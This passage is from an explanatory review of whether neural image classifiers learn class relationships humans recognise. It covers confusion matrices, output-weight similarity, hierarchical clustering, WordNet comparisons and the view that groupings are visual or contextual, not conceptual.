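# Do image classifiers learn class relationships that humans would recognise, or are they read into the visualisations?

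## What a class relationship in an image classifier is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers tune on labelled pictures until the network produces the right labels. Each label on the list is a class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". In ordinary training, the list does not record any relationships between classes, such as that tabbies are more like dogs than like trucks, or that tabbies and dogs are both animals.

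When researchers work out which classes a trained network treats alike, cats tend to end up near dogs and fire trucks near other vehicles. The researchers draw the result as a tree, a coloured grid or a map, and readers recognise their own categories in it. People disagree about whether those categories are really in the network, partly because they measure different things and call them by the same name.

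### From picture to score

A stack of layers first turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand of them. This is the feature vector. One last layer, the output layer, then turns the feature vector into a score for each class. It holds a weight vector for every class, as long as the feature vector itself. To score class k, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

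score of class k = wₖ · z + bₖ

Here z is the feature vector, wₖ is the weight vector of class k, and bₖ is the constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the most probable class is the network's prediction.

During training each picture comes with a one-hot label: a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, multiplies the logarithm of each class's probability by that class's entry in the label, then adds up the results and flips the sign. Since all the entries but one are zero, a single term survives:

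penalty = −log(probability of the true class)

Suppose the network gives a picture of a tabby a probability of 0.6 for "tabby cat". The penalty is about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 goes to "tiger cat" or "fire truck". *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) and *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) both start from this limitation and propose training methods that remove it. In the standard version, the labels don't indicate that cats resemble dogs, so any resemblance that turns up must come from something else. The most obvious source is the pictures, because cats and dogs both have fur and four legs and are often photographed in similar settings, such as on sofas. The design of the network could also contribute, and so could the person doing the measuring.

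### The pictures and the dictionary

Most of the evidence comes from a few public collections. ImageNet, as Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, describe it, has more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories. An "ImageNet classifier" normally means a network trained on the 1,000 classes of a 2012 competition, with about 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 more for checking. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 6,000 pictures each of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 pictures, only 32 pixels square, in 100 classes that come ready sorted into 20 superclasses. (A superclass is a broader category that contains several classes.)

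ImageNet's classes are nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy by the relation "is a kind of". A golden retriever is a kind of retriever, which is a kind of sporting dog, and so on up through "mammal" and "organism" to "entity". The 1,000 competition classes are all at the tips of WordNet's branches, so none contains another, and ordinary training does not use the hierarchy. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) counts 522 artefact classes, 398 animal classes and 80 others.

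WordNet is the usual stand-in for human opinion about which classes belong together, and researchers usually measure the distance between two classes by counting the steps between their nouns in its hierarchy. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full paths of three classes. The golden retriever is 18 levels down, the garbage truck 12 and the coral reef 8. The paths of the dog and the truck split at "whole", and those of the dog and the reef split one level higher, at "object", so the truck is the dog's closer relative. Yet along these paths the dog is 22 steps from the truck and only 20 from the reef. The step count depends on how finely WordNet's editors divided up dogs and trucks, as well as on what the things are.

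### Where the relationships come from

One way to measure class relationships is to look at the network's mistakes. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often pictures of each class are labelled as each other class. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, turn this table into a measure of similarity. They divide each row by its total to get error rates. Then they average the two rates for each pair of classes, because a network may label cats as dogs more often than dogs as cats. The method records what the network does and needs no access to its inside. Its weakness is that good networks make few mistakes. In experiments by Malashin and colleagues, a standard network called ResNet-50 labels 79 per cent of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly. That leaves about 10,500 mistakes across 999,000 possible confusions, so nearly 99 per cent of those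 cells must be empty. An empty cell could mean that two classes have nothing in common, or just that the test used too few pictures.

Researchers can also measure class relationships using feature vectors. They run many pictures of each class through the network, average the feature vectors for each class, and measure the distances between the averages. This gives a distance for every pair of classes, including pairs that the network never mixes up, and it works even for networks that have no output layer for classes. However, the distances depend on which pictures are used, and the averages don't show how widely each class is spread.

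The third source is the output layer, and it requires no pictures. Each class already has a weight vector there, and the angle between two of them shows how alike the network's scoring of the two classes is. The standard measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it is close to 1, a picture that scores high for one class will tend to score high for the other. This practice is common. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, defines distances between classes this way, using the output layers of ten ImageNet classifiers.

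Whichever source a researcher picks, the product is a class-similarity matrix, a table that gives for every pair of classes how alike the network treats them. (Subtracting similarities from 1 is a common way to turn it into a table of distances.)

### Scoring the agreement between two tables

To ask whether a network's relationships resemble WordNet's, or whether two networks resemble each other, researchers compare whole tables. Take each pair of classes once, leaving out every class's comparison with itself, and write down two numbers for the pair: its distance d in one table and its distance e in the other. The usual score is the correlation between the two columns,

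r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

where d̄ and ē are the averages. It is 1 if the two distances rise together along a straight line and 0 if there is no such trend. Malashin and colleagues use this formula (under the name "cophenetic correlation", which more often means a check on how well a tree preserves the distances that went into it). Their best match between WordNet and a network's features is about 0.6. Squared, that is 0.36: a straight-line fit to the WordNet distances would account for roughly a third of the variation in the network's distances.

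Small choices in the calculation can inflate the correlation. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, correlated the rank order of the pairs rather than the raw numbers, which is sensible when the two tables use different scales. They found a correlation of 0.39 between WordNet similarity and the confusions of five CIFAR-100 networks. But they included each class's comparison with itself in the tables. To their credit, they reported that a dummy measure, which recorded only whether two classes were identical, reached 0.21. When they shuffled the class names in the WordNet table, its correlation with their combined measure of visual similarity disappeared. More studies should run this shuffle test, because the 4,950 pairs among 100 classes are not independent. Each class appears in 99 pairs, and an ordinary significance test that ignores this overlap will overstate the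 significance of the result.

Some studies measure agreement with the cosine instead, treating each table as one long vector. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) does this after rescaling the entries to lie between 0 and 1, and most of its networks score above 0.8 against WordNet. These scores can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.6. Two tables of unrelated random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a correlation near zero but a cosine near 0.75, because no entry is negative. Entries in real tables are not uniformly distributed, so the cosine between unrelated ones will be different, but it won't be zero.

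With that caution, the three sources agree only in part. For one network, MobileNetV2, Filus and Żarski got cosines of about 0.92 to 0.95 between the table built from output weights and the tables built from class averages. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a close match, which is that very long training drives each class's weight vector towards the direction of its class average. Tables built from confusions agree less well with the weights, and Filus and Żarski attribute this to the many empty cells.

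### Turning a table into a tree

A table of half a million pairs is too large to read, so researchers often convert it into a class tree by agglomerative clustering. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) describes the procedure in full. Each class starts as its own group. The algorithm merges the two closest groups, then recomputes the distance from the new group to each of the others, for instance as the average distance over all pairs of members, one from each group. It repeats these steps until one group is left.

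Kang and Lin give a made-up table of similarities for six classes, which shows the procedure well. Call the classes A to F. The most similar pair is A and B, at 0.11, with A and F just behind at 0.105. B and F are never confused, so once A and B have merged, F's similarity to the pair drops to the average of 0.105 and 0, which is 0.0525. Carrying on in the same way gives:

| Step | Groups merged | Similarity |
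|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B | 0.11 |
| 2 | D with E | 0.08 |
| 3 | C with D, E | 0.075 |
| 4 | F with A, B | 0.0525 |
| 5 | A, B, F with C, D, E | 0.0017 |

The last merger joins two groups that have almost nothing to do with each other, because the algorithm keeps merging until only one group is left. Six classes always give five mergers and a thousand classes always give 999, so even a table of pure noise would produce a complete tree. The first merger is fragile too, since a few more confusions between A and F would have paired those two and left B to join later. Wu and colleagues stress both problems and propose testing at each merger whether the two groups differ by more than chance. The shape of the tree also depends on the rule for recomputing distances. The algorithm doesn't name the branches. When a published tree has "mammal" written at a fork, somebody added the word afterwards,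 commonly by looking up the nearest WordNet category that covers everything below.

Trees for the same network can also differ when their distances come from different sources. Kang and Lin built a tree from the confusions of WideResNet28, a network with 97.61 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the frog stood apart from the other animals. A tree built for the same network with the method from *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), which clusters the output layer's weight vectors, grouped the frog with the bird. The two methods also merge groups by different rules, which may explain part of the difference.

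### What "the network learned a hierarchy" can mean

*HCL-FF* (2026) builds a class tree from output weights and calls it semantically meaningful because classes with similar weight vectors are easier to confuse and so merge earlier. This argument reasonably supports calling it a tree of confusable classes, but calling it semantically meaningful requires a further step. The sentence "the network learned a hierarchy" can hide several such steps, so it helps to separate four claims.

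The most modest claim is that the structure exceeds chance. The natural control is a set of random superclasses with the same sizes as the real ones. Malashin and colleagues ran this control on ImageNet with three superclasses: artefacts, animals and the rest. Their ResNet-50 mislabels 21 of every 100 pictures. About 2 of those 21 mistakes land in the wrong superclass when the superclasses are real, far fewer than the about 12 that do when they are random.

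The structure may not come from training. Pictures of ships and airplanes already contain a lot of blue, and even a network with random weights may keep blue pictures together. Testing whether training produced the structure requires a comparison with an untrained network or with the raw images.

Another claim is that the structure matches human categories. If a network grouped its classes by typical background colour, the grouping would be stronger than chance and might well result from training, but few people would call it a taxonomy. Testing this claim requires a record of how people categorise things, and WordNet is a convenient but imperfect one.

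The strongest claim is that the network uses the structure. The formula for a class's score contains only the feature vector and that class's own weights and constant, so it does not require the network to classify an image as "animal" before "tabby cat". The grouping could be a by-product that has no effect on the network's answers. Researchers can test this by disrupting the grouping and checking whether the answers change.

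There are three views on how far classifiers learn class relationships that people would recognise. Alsallakh and colleagues hold that classifiers do learn them, having found that more than 98 per cent of ImageNet misclassifications fall inside two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. Wan and colleagues hold that the relationships are visual and not conceptual. A bird may belong with a plane because both appear against the sky, although WordNet puts the bird nearer to a cat. The sceptical view is that much of the relationship comes from whoever chose the distance measure and the merging rule, named the branches and then interpreted the picture.

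## The view that classifiers learn relationships people recognise

A classifier's mistakes, scores and output weights all tend to place a tabby closer to a dog than to a fire truck, and networks with different designs produce much the same groups of classes. People who hold this view conclude that the groups come from what the network learned, and that we recognise them because they reflect real similarities among the things in the pictures.

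### Confusions over 10,000 categories

The observation predates the neural networks now under debate. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested image classifiers on 9 million pictures from 10,184 ImageNet categories, when few collections had more than 200. They used four methods, none of them a neural network. The most reliable counted small patterns of edges in each region of a picture and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for every category. The best accuracy fell from 34 per cent on 200 categories to 6.4 per cent on all of them, leaving many mistakes to study.

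Deng and colleagues drew the confusion matrix for the 7,404 categories at the tips of WordNet's branches, with the rows and columns in WordNet's order. Confusions unrelated to WordNet would have been scattered over the whole grid, but these gathered in square blocks along the diagonal. The two clearest blocks roughly matched "artifacts" and "animals", and smaller blocks appeared inside them. Because the order came from WordNet, nobody could have picked it to make the blocks appear, so this is a fairer test than sorting a matrix by similarity. Deng and colleagues still called the match "by no means exact", and faint horizontal and vertical stripes cross the matrix where the confusions don't fit WordNet.

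They also used WordNet to predict how hard a set of categories would be to classify. They defined the distance between two categories as the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is the number of steps on the longest path from that ancestor down to a leaf, and averaged this distance over all pairs in a set. Sets with a low average, such as 134 kinds of fungus, were hard for all four methods. Accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times as high as on the fungi. The comparison covers only a handful of sets, but their order of difficulty was the same for every method.

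Hand-designed features were enough to produce these blocks, so at least some of the structure is in the pictures before any network processes them. This is compatible with the view, which only requires that there be structure for the network to learn.

### The information in wrong answers

A confusion matrix records only the network's top answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the small probabilities the network assigns to other classes are also informative. A network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot.

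They used these probabilities to train a small network to imitate a large one, a procedure they called distillation. The difficulty is that the probabilities of wrong answers are often too close to zero to affect training. So they divided every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose a picture of a BMW gets scores of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent. At T = 5 they are 70, 21 and 9 per cent, and the gap between the last two is large enough for the small network to learn to rank "garbage truck" above "carrot".

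Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used for this matching. After they raised the small network's bias term for that class, it still classified 98.6 per cent of the test 3s correctly, although they chose the size of the increase to suit the test set, which makes the result look a little better than it otherwise would. The small network had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

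I doubt a reader could have put that information there, since a second, smaller network used it without anyone visualising it. But the information is about shape, and the smaller network needed only the fact that some handwritten 2s look like 3s.

Hinton and colleagues found groupings closer to everyday categories using a Google collection of 100 million pictures with 15,000 labels. They clustered the labels that a network tended to predict together. One cluster held models of car, and another held tea parties, Easter, bridal showers and baby showers. A third held several kinds of bridge, along with "chimney".

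### Blocks, and two blocks

Alsallakh and colleagues give the fullest statement of the view in a 2017 paper on Blocks, an interactive program they built. Blocks links a class hierarchy to the confusion matrix, a map of how strongly each neuron responds to each class, and the images. A user can load a ready-made hierarchy or build one by sorting the confusion matrix and judging whether the result looks plausible.

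Sorting the matrices of several public ImageNet networks by similarity showed that more than 98 per cent of misclassifications fall inside two blocks, natural objects and artefacts. Artefacts make up about half of ImageNet's classes, so if mistakes landed on random classes, they would stay within their own block only about half the time.

Later work supports the pattern but with a lower figure. Malashin and colleagues found that around 90 per cent of ResNet-50's mistakes stayed inside their superclass. The two studies used different networks, and Malashin and colleagues took their three superclasses from WordNet. Some of the difference may arise because sorting by similarity can place a hard-to-place class in whichever block it gets confused with. The number of blocks isn't fixed either. In *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alsallakh,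 Jourabloo and colleagues put the matrix in WordNet's order and outlined three blocks: organisms, artefacts and food.

Alsallakh and colleagues also watched the blocks form as they trained AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The main blocks were already visible after one epoch (a single pass through the training images). Subgroups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end most confusions stayed within narrow groups such as breeds of dog. The researchers attributed the early separation to the network's first layers, but others dispute this explanation.

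They then looked for neurons that respond to a whole superclass. To rank the neurons for a group G, they used this ratio:

relevance = lower quartile of responses to pictures in G / upper quartile of responses to all other pictures

A value above 1 means that three quarters of the group's pictures produce a response above some level, while three quarters of the other pictures produce a response below it. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network of that period, they found neurons that picked out wheeled vehicles, but in an early layer they found none that did so specifically.

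Such neurons often responded to shape, pose and background. Shape and pose together distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background helped with fishes and geological formations. Some neurons that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because the two share a pose. No neuron responded significantly differently to "devices" than to everything else. Alsallakh and colleagues inferred that devices vary so much in appearance that the network learns features for each class separately. People mostly group devices by what they are for, so the lack of a neuron for devices is consistent with a network that finds superclasses where the members look alike.

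The blocks also helped to find faults in the dataset. Frequent confusions far from the diagonal pointed to problems such as two separate classes for missiles, or a class for monitors alongside one for desktop computers. Such problems affected about 5 per cent of the classes. If the structure existed only in the viewer's head, it would probably not have helped to find them.

### Does teaching the groups help?

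If networks learn class groups anyway, teaching them the groups directly might improve them. Alsallakh and colleagues attached extra outputs to AlexNet's early and middle layers. Each output sorted the pictures into superclasses, three at the first layer and more at later ones, and its mistakes counted in training. They removed the extra outputs afterwards, so the finished network was no larger than before. Its top-1 error, the share of pictures for which its first answer is wrong, fell from 42.6 to 34.33 per cent. Its top-5 error, the share for which none of its first five answers is right, fell from 19.6 to 13.02 per cent.

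Those are big improvements, and the paper attributes them entirely to the hierarchy. The results table can't support that, because it compares only standard AlexNet and the hierarchy-aware version. The extra outputs supply information about groups, but they also send corrections directly to layers that otherwise get them only from the final output. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a third network with the same extra outputs but arbitrary groups of the same sizes. Alsallakh and colleagues later gave a plausible explanation, that a network made to recognise a bear as a mammal will rely less on the snow behind it, but they again reported no such control.

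*B-CNN* (2017) describes a network with the same kind of branches, which predict coarse labels at earlier layers and fine ones at the end. Brust and Denzler's *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) changed the training penalty instead. They encoded WordNet's hierarchy in the labels and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.1 to 54.2 per cent. This result is at best partly comparable, since their baseline was weaker than plain AlexNet.

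*Making Better Mistakes* comes closer to providing the missing control. Its experiments rewarded a ResNet-18 for keeping its mistakes close to the right answer in a class hierarchy. On 608 ImageNet classes, the plain network had a top-1 error of 31.58 per cent, and the versions trained with the hierarchy had errors of 31.72 per cent or more. On 1,010 species of plants and animals, the best of these versions tied with the plain network. At several settings, a shuffled hierarchy gave a lower top-1 error than the real one. So a meaningful hierarchy does not guarantee better accuracy, although a penalty at the output differs from AlexNet's extra outputs.

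The same shuffle also produced evidence for the view. Networks trained on the shuffled hierarchy were very bad at keeping their mistakes close together within it. Networks could learn to keep their mistakes within "birds" much more easily than within a random collection of species. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports a similar result for networks that were first trained on fine labels and then had to tell 11 superclasses apart. Fine labels that divided the superclasses at random gave the worst results of all the alternatives.

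Cha, Kim and Lee (2019), in *Hierarchical Auxiliary Learning*, did compare arbitrary and meaningful groups side by side, on CIFAR-10. Their network receives the correct superclass as a hint along with each picture, even in the test, so it can't settle what happened with AlexNet. The results are still interesting:

| Hint | Classes left | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6.81% |
| Animal or transport | 6 or 4 | 6.46% |
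| Odd or even position in the class list | 5 | 5.30% |
| One of five meaningful pairs | 2 | 5.13% |
| First or second half of the class list | 5 | 3.30% |

The most helpful hint was an arbitrary one, which cut the alphabetical-looking class list in half, but its success may still reflect meaningful relationships between classes. The cut separates the partners in all five pairs of similar classes (car and truck, cat and dog, deer and horse, airplane and ship, bird and frog), while the odd-even hint separates only deer from horse. If most of the network's errors are between partners in these pairs, a hint that separates them will help a lot, and "animal or transport" will help very little because the network seldom confuses the two. Cha and colleagues give another explanation, based on how cleanly their network separated the hints internally, and both explanations could be true.

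None of this repeats the AlexNet experiment with random groups of the same sizes, so the gain in accuracy only weakly supports the view, and the confusions are better evidence.

### Groups from scores alone

In *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem of empty cells in the confusion matrix by using the classifier's scores. They list each class's scores for every picture in a collection and define the similarity of two classes as the correlation between their lists, so two classes are similar if pictures that score high for one tend to score high for the other. Correct predictions count as much as wrong ones, and the pictures don't need labels. They recommend raw scores or ranks over probabilities, because most probabilities are near zero and using them makes only the tightest small clusters stand out.

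They tried this on an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The sorted matrix split into two large blocks, rooms and outdoor scenes. The people who compiled the dataset had made the same division in their taxonomy, which the method did not use.

A network trained to name 2,622 celebrities is a better test, because its labels are names with no taxonomy. Its matrix split into men and women, with subgroups by skin colour, hair colour and wrinkles. It also had a cluster of people who wear glasses and another of actors known mostly from black-and-white photographs, though few people would group celebrities by type of film. Alsallakh and colleagues checked the glasses cluster by finding pictures of the same celebrities without their glasses. The scores for those pictures dropped significantly, and the network often got the names wrong. The glasses cluster therefore reflects something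 the network learned rather than how the matrix was drawn.

The paper also concedes that more than one ordering of a large matrix is plausible, and advises readers to try several clustering rules.

### Newer networks

Several recent studies have found similar structure elsewhere. Filus and colleagues linked classes with similar output weights in eight architectures, then measured how deep in WordNet the linked classes shared an ancestor. The shared ancestors were much more specific than "animal" or "artefact", and the deeper they were, the better the weights matched the network's actual confusions.

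*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) compares circuits, the sets of internal connections that a network relies on for particular classes. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share far more connections with each other than with the circuit for "revolver". The revolver circuit overlaps most with those for rifles. These relationships are therefore present in the network's own connections. However, the network, OpenCLIP, learned from captions, so some of the grouping may come from language. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds ImageNet's taxonomy in the later layers of DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels.

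*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that cats and dogs lie closer to each other than to cars in both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. This adds little support for the view, because with only three classes, a given pair would be closest one time in three by chance.

The broadest recent evidence is from November 2026. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig pool the output layers of ten ImageNet classifiers. Five are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns, and five are Vision Transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. They put the ten tables of distances between output weights on a common scale and average them:

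D(i, j) = (1/10) × Σₘ Dₘ(i, j)

The result, which they call "semantic distance", measures how differently, on average, ten networks score two classes, without using a dictionary or human judgement. In the pooled table, the nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, "holster" is among weapons, and "coral reef" is among sea creatures. The separate tables for a Vision Transformer, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 show similar neighbourhoods and differ mainly in the finer order.

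To test whether the distance predicts anything, they cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them into the emptied backgrounds of others, making 953,862 composites. They counted an object as recognised when a network's top prediction was its label, so this measure also involves no people. Accuracy fell steadily as the pasted object's class got further from the class of the object it replaced. The drop from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 furthest averaged 14.5 percentage points across 35 networks, and 13.3 points among 21 networks from families not used to calculate the distance.

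A simpler test used the backgrounds alone. When a network misclassified an empty scene, the class it chose was among the missing object's 25 nearest neighbours about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for shuffled labels. The pooled distances clearly help predict how other networks behave. The result also suggests that surroundings are part of what makes two classes neighbours.

### What agreement between networks can prove

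I think agreement between classifiers rules out the possibility that readers invent the relationships entirely. Clustering turns even noise into a tree, but ten tables of independent noise would give ten unrelated sets of neighbours. If a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer both put holsters next to weapons, the numbers matched before anybody named the group or drew anything. A reader can still exaggerate the match, for instance by choosing which classes to show.

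The ten networks are not independent, though. Two of the Vision Transformers use the same design at different picture sizes, and all ten networks were trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet labels. Anything the training pictures have in common can make the networks agree, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. If every network grouped fish with coral because both are usually surrounded by blue, the tables would match very well.

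In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig took three networks that had first learned without labels and fitted a new output layer to each. The resulting distances agreed only moderately with the pooled ones, with rank correlations of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.56, but recognition still fell with distance on all three. When they measured distance by steps in WordNet instead, recognition fell and then rose again. This suggests that the classifiers share something other than simply WordNet's taxonomy, but the study did not compare it with human judgements of similarity. Most of its examples also can't show whether the shared relationships reflect appearance or meaning, because hens, for instance, both look like other birds and belong to the same category. Separating the two would take classes that look alike but are unrelated in meaning, or the reverse.

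## The view that the relationships are visual, not conceptual

People who take the middle position accept that the groups exist and that the network learned them, but they doubt that the groups have much to do with meaning. They think a classifier groups things that look alike or appear in similar scenes, and that we mistake the result for a taxonomy because related things usually look alike. A tabby and a tiger cat are both cats, but both also have stripes and pointed ears, so a network that responded only to stripes and ears would also group them together.

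Wan and colleagues give the standard example: birds and planes both appear against the sky, although WordNet puts birds nearer to cats. Fish and boats share water, and pencils and wires share a cylindrical shape. WordNet has no nouns for groups like these. Anyone who uses WordNet to name the branches of a class tree will have to put a very general noun over fish and boats, which won't tell readers that the two share water.

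The bird is the best-known example for this view, but it is not enough evidence. Wan and colleagues use it to explain why they build trees from output weights, and do not present it as a finding. When Kang and Lin applied the same method to a CIFAR-10 network, it grouped the bird with the frog, another animal, but one seldom pictured against the sky.

### Related things look alike in the raw pictures

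If the view is right, related things should look alike even by a crude measure. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, tested this a year before AlexNet, on more than 9 million pictures in almost 15,000 categories. They described each picture with GIST, a method that lays a four-by-four grid over the picture and records how strongly edges run in various directions in each cell. This captures the rough layout of a scene, and it involves no training on object names. For semantic distance they used a formula based on the sizes of WordNet categories:

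distance(S, T) = 2 log p(A) − log p(S) − log p(T)

Here p is the share of all ImageNet pictures that belong to a category, and A is the most specific category that contains both S and T. The distance is small when A is not much bigger than S and T. By this formula, carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish.

Visual distance rose continuously with semantic distance. A program that sorted pictures by layout alone would therefore recover part of WordNet without learning anything about animals or tools.

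Deselaers and Ferrari then repeated the measurement on about 142,000 pictures, using only the part inside a box around the object. Among close relatives, such as dogs and horses, visual distance now grew faster as the categories became less related, because shared backgrounds had been making the whole pictures look alike. Among very distant categories, whole pictures kept getting less alike, while the differences between cropped objects levelled off, as if all unrelated objects were about equally different. Deselaers and Ferrari attribute this to the surroundings, since animals and man-made objects appear in very different places. If they are right, backgrounds account for some of the familiar split between animals and artefacts.

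The members of some categories share a meaning but not an appearance. Deselaers and Ferrari picked the most typical picture in each category and measured how well it represented the category's other pictures. It did so best for specific natural categories, such as rift valleys and Atlantic mantas, and worst for man-made things that people define by their function, such as grates. This is consistent with the work of Alsallakh and colleagues, who did not find a neuron for "devices".

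### Ten measures on CIFAR-100

Brust and Denzler measured the link between visual and semantic similarity in several ways, and included a network's confusions in the comparison. For every pair of CIFAR-100 classes, they calculated five semantic similarities from WordNet. Two depend on the number of steps between the classes, two compare the classes' sets of ancestors, and one is a version of the distance that Deselaers and Ferrari used. The five agree closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, but they are all based on WordNet.

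The visual measures agree much less, at 0.17 on average. Two of them compare pictures pixel by pixel, one compares local structure in a way that suits human eyesight better, and one uses GIST. The last is the confusions of five ResNet-32 networks, which is an odd choice for a measure of appearance, because whether confusions follow appearance is part of what Brust and Denzler wanted to find out. They averaged each set of five into a single score and obtained these rank correlations:

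| Comparison | Correlation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity with WordNet similarity | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Network confusions with WordNet similarity | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Network confusions with the four image-only measures | 0.21 | – |
| Visual similarity with shuffled WordNet similarity | none | – |

The baseline is a dummy measure that records only whether two classes are identical. Brust and Denzler use it to represent the assumption that different classes look different. The small gap between 0.23 and the baseline's 0.17 is misleading, because the 0.17 follows mostly from the size of the table. A table of 100 classes has 10,000 cells, and 100 of them compare a class with itself. Any measure that ranks those 100 cells first and has no ties will correlate with the dummy at √(3 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is 0.17, however it ranks the other 9,900. Leaving out the self-comparisons would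 lower the 0.23 by only about 0.02.

The shuffled table is a better control. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the link between visual similarity and WordNet is real, though weak. It may be weaker than 0.23 suggests, because the confusions make up a fifth of the visual score and match WordNet more closely than the full score does.

Brust and Denzler also looked for the pairs of classes on which the visual and semantic rankings disagreed most, and the top three all combined "forest" with an animal. The pictures look alike because the animals usually have a forest-like background, but WordNet puts forests and animals far apart. The researchers suspect that the labels cause part of the disagreement, because a label reduces a whole picture to one noun. Fuller descriptions, such as "a deer standing among trees" and "a forest of many trees", are close in meaning as well as in appearance.

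### Where networks and WordNet disagree

*Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) directly compared classes' nearest neighbours in a network with their nearest neighbours in WordNet. Lu compressed the 1,000 outputs of GoogLeNet into 200 components, described each class by its weights in those components, and found the closest classes by cosine similarity. For WordNet, Lu measured closeness by the number of steps between classes.

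| Class | Closest in the network | Closest in WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian cat | tabby cat, tiger cat, tiger, lynx, Siamese cat | Persian cat, tiger cat, Siamese cat, tabby cat, cougar |
| Soccer ball | rugby ball, croquet ball, racket, tennis ball, football helmet | croquet ball, golf ball, baseball, ping-pong ball, punching bag |
| Mushroom | bolete, agaric, stinkhorn, earthstar, hen-of-the-woods | cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli, cauliflower |
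| Red wine | wine bottle, beer glass, goblet, measuring cup | eggnog, cup, espresso, menu, meat loaf |

Lu calls classes that are close together in the network's outputs "visual" neighbours, but the calculation doesn't separate appearance from meaning. All five of the mushroom's neighbours in the network are fungi, whereas WordNet evidently groups it with vegetables. Most people would say that a mushroom has more in common with a bolete than with a cucumber, so the network's grouping arguably captures the concept better than WordNet's does.

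Red wine fits the view better, because photographs usually show wine in a glass or bottle, and a measuring cup is also a transparent vessel. Four chosen classes can't show how common either case is.

The clearest recent example of a misleading neighbour comes from *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026). Its method, GRAPHIC, attaches a simple classifier to each of several layers of a network and trains each classifier to reproduce the network's predictions. GRAPHIC then draws their confusions as a graph with arrows between classes. In the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a strong arrow often runs from "flatfish" to "man", but none runs back, because many of the flatfish pictures show anglers holding their catch.

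Fröhlich and colleagues attribute this confusion to context, not to any real visual similarity between men and flatfish. The missing return arrow supports their explanation, since a picture of a flatfish often contains a man but a picture of a man rarely contains a flatfish. Many studies would lose this clue because they average the two directions of confusion, as Brust and Denzler and Kang and Lin do, which would make men and flatfish look mildly alike.

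GRAPHIC also showed that the network often confuses maples with oaks. Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the maples in the collection often have red or yellow leaves, while most of the oaks are green, so they recoloured five pictures of each. When they turned three autumn maples green, the network relabelled two as oaks and one as a willow. Giving autumn colours to a maple that the network had called an oak corrected the mistake. For the fifth maple, which the network had already recognised, the probability of "maple" rose only from 14.62 to 15.67 per cent. Autumn colours turned two of the five oaks into maples in the network's classification and made "maple" more probable for the other three. Ten pictures are very few, but because only the colour changed, the results are evidence that colour contributes to the confusion.

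### When people make the same mistakes

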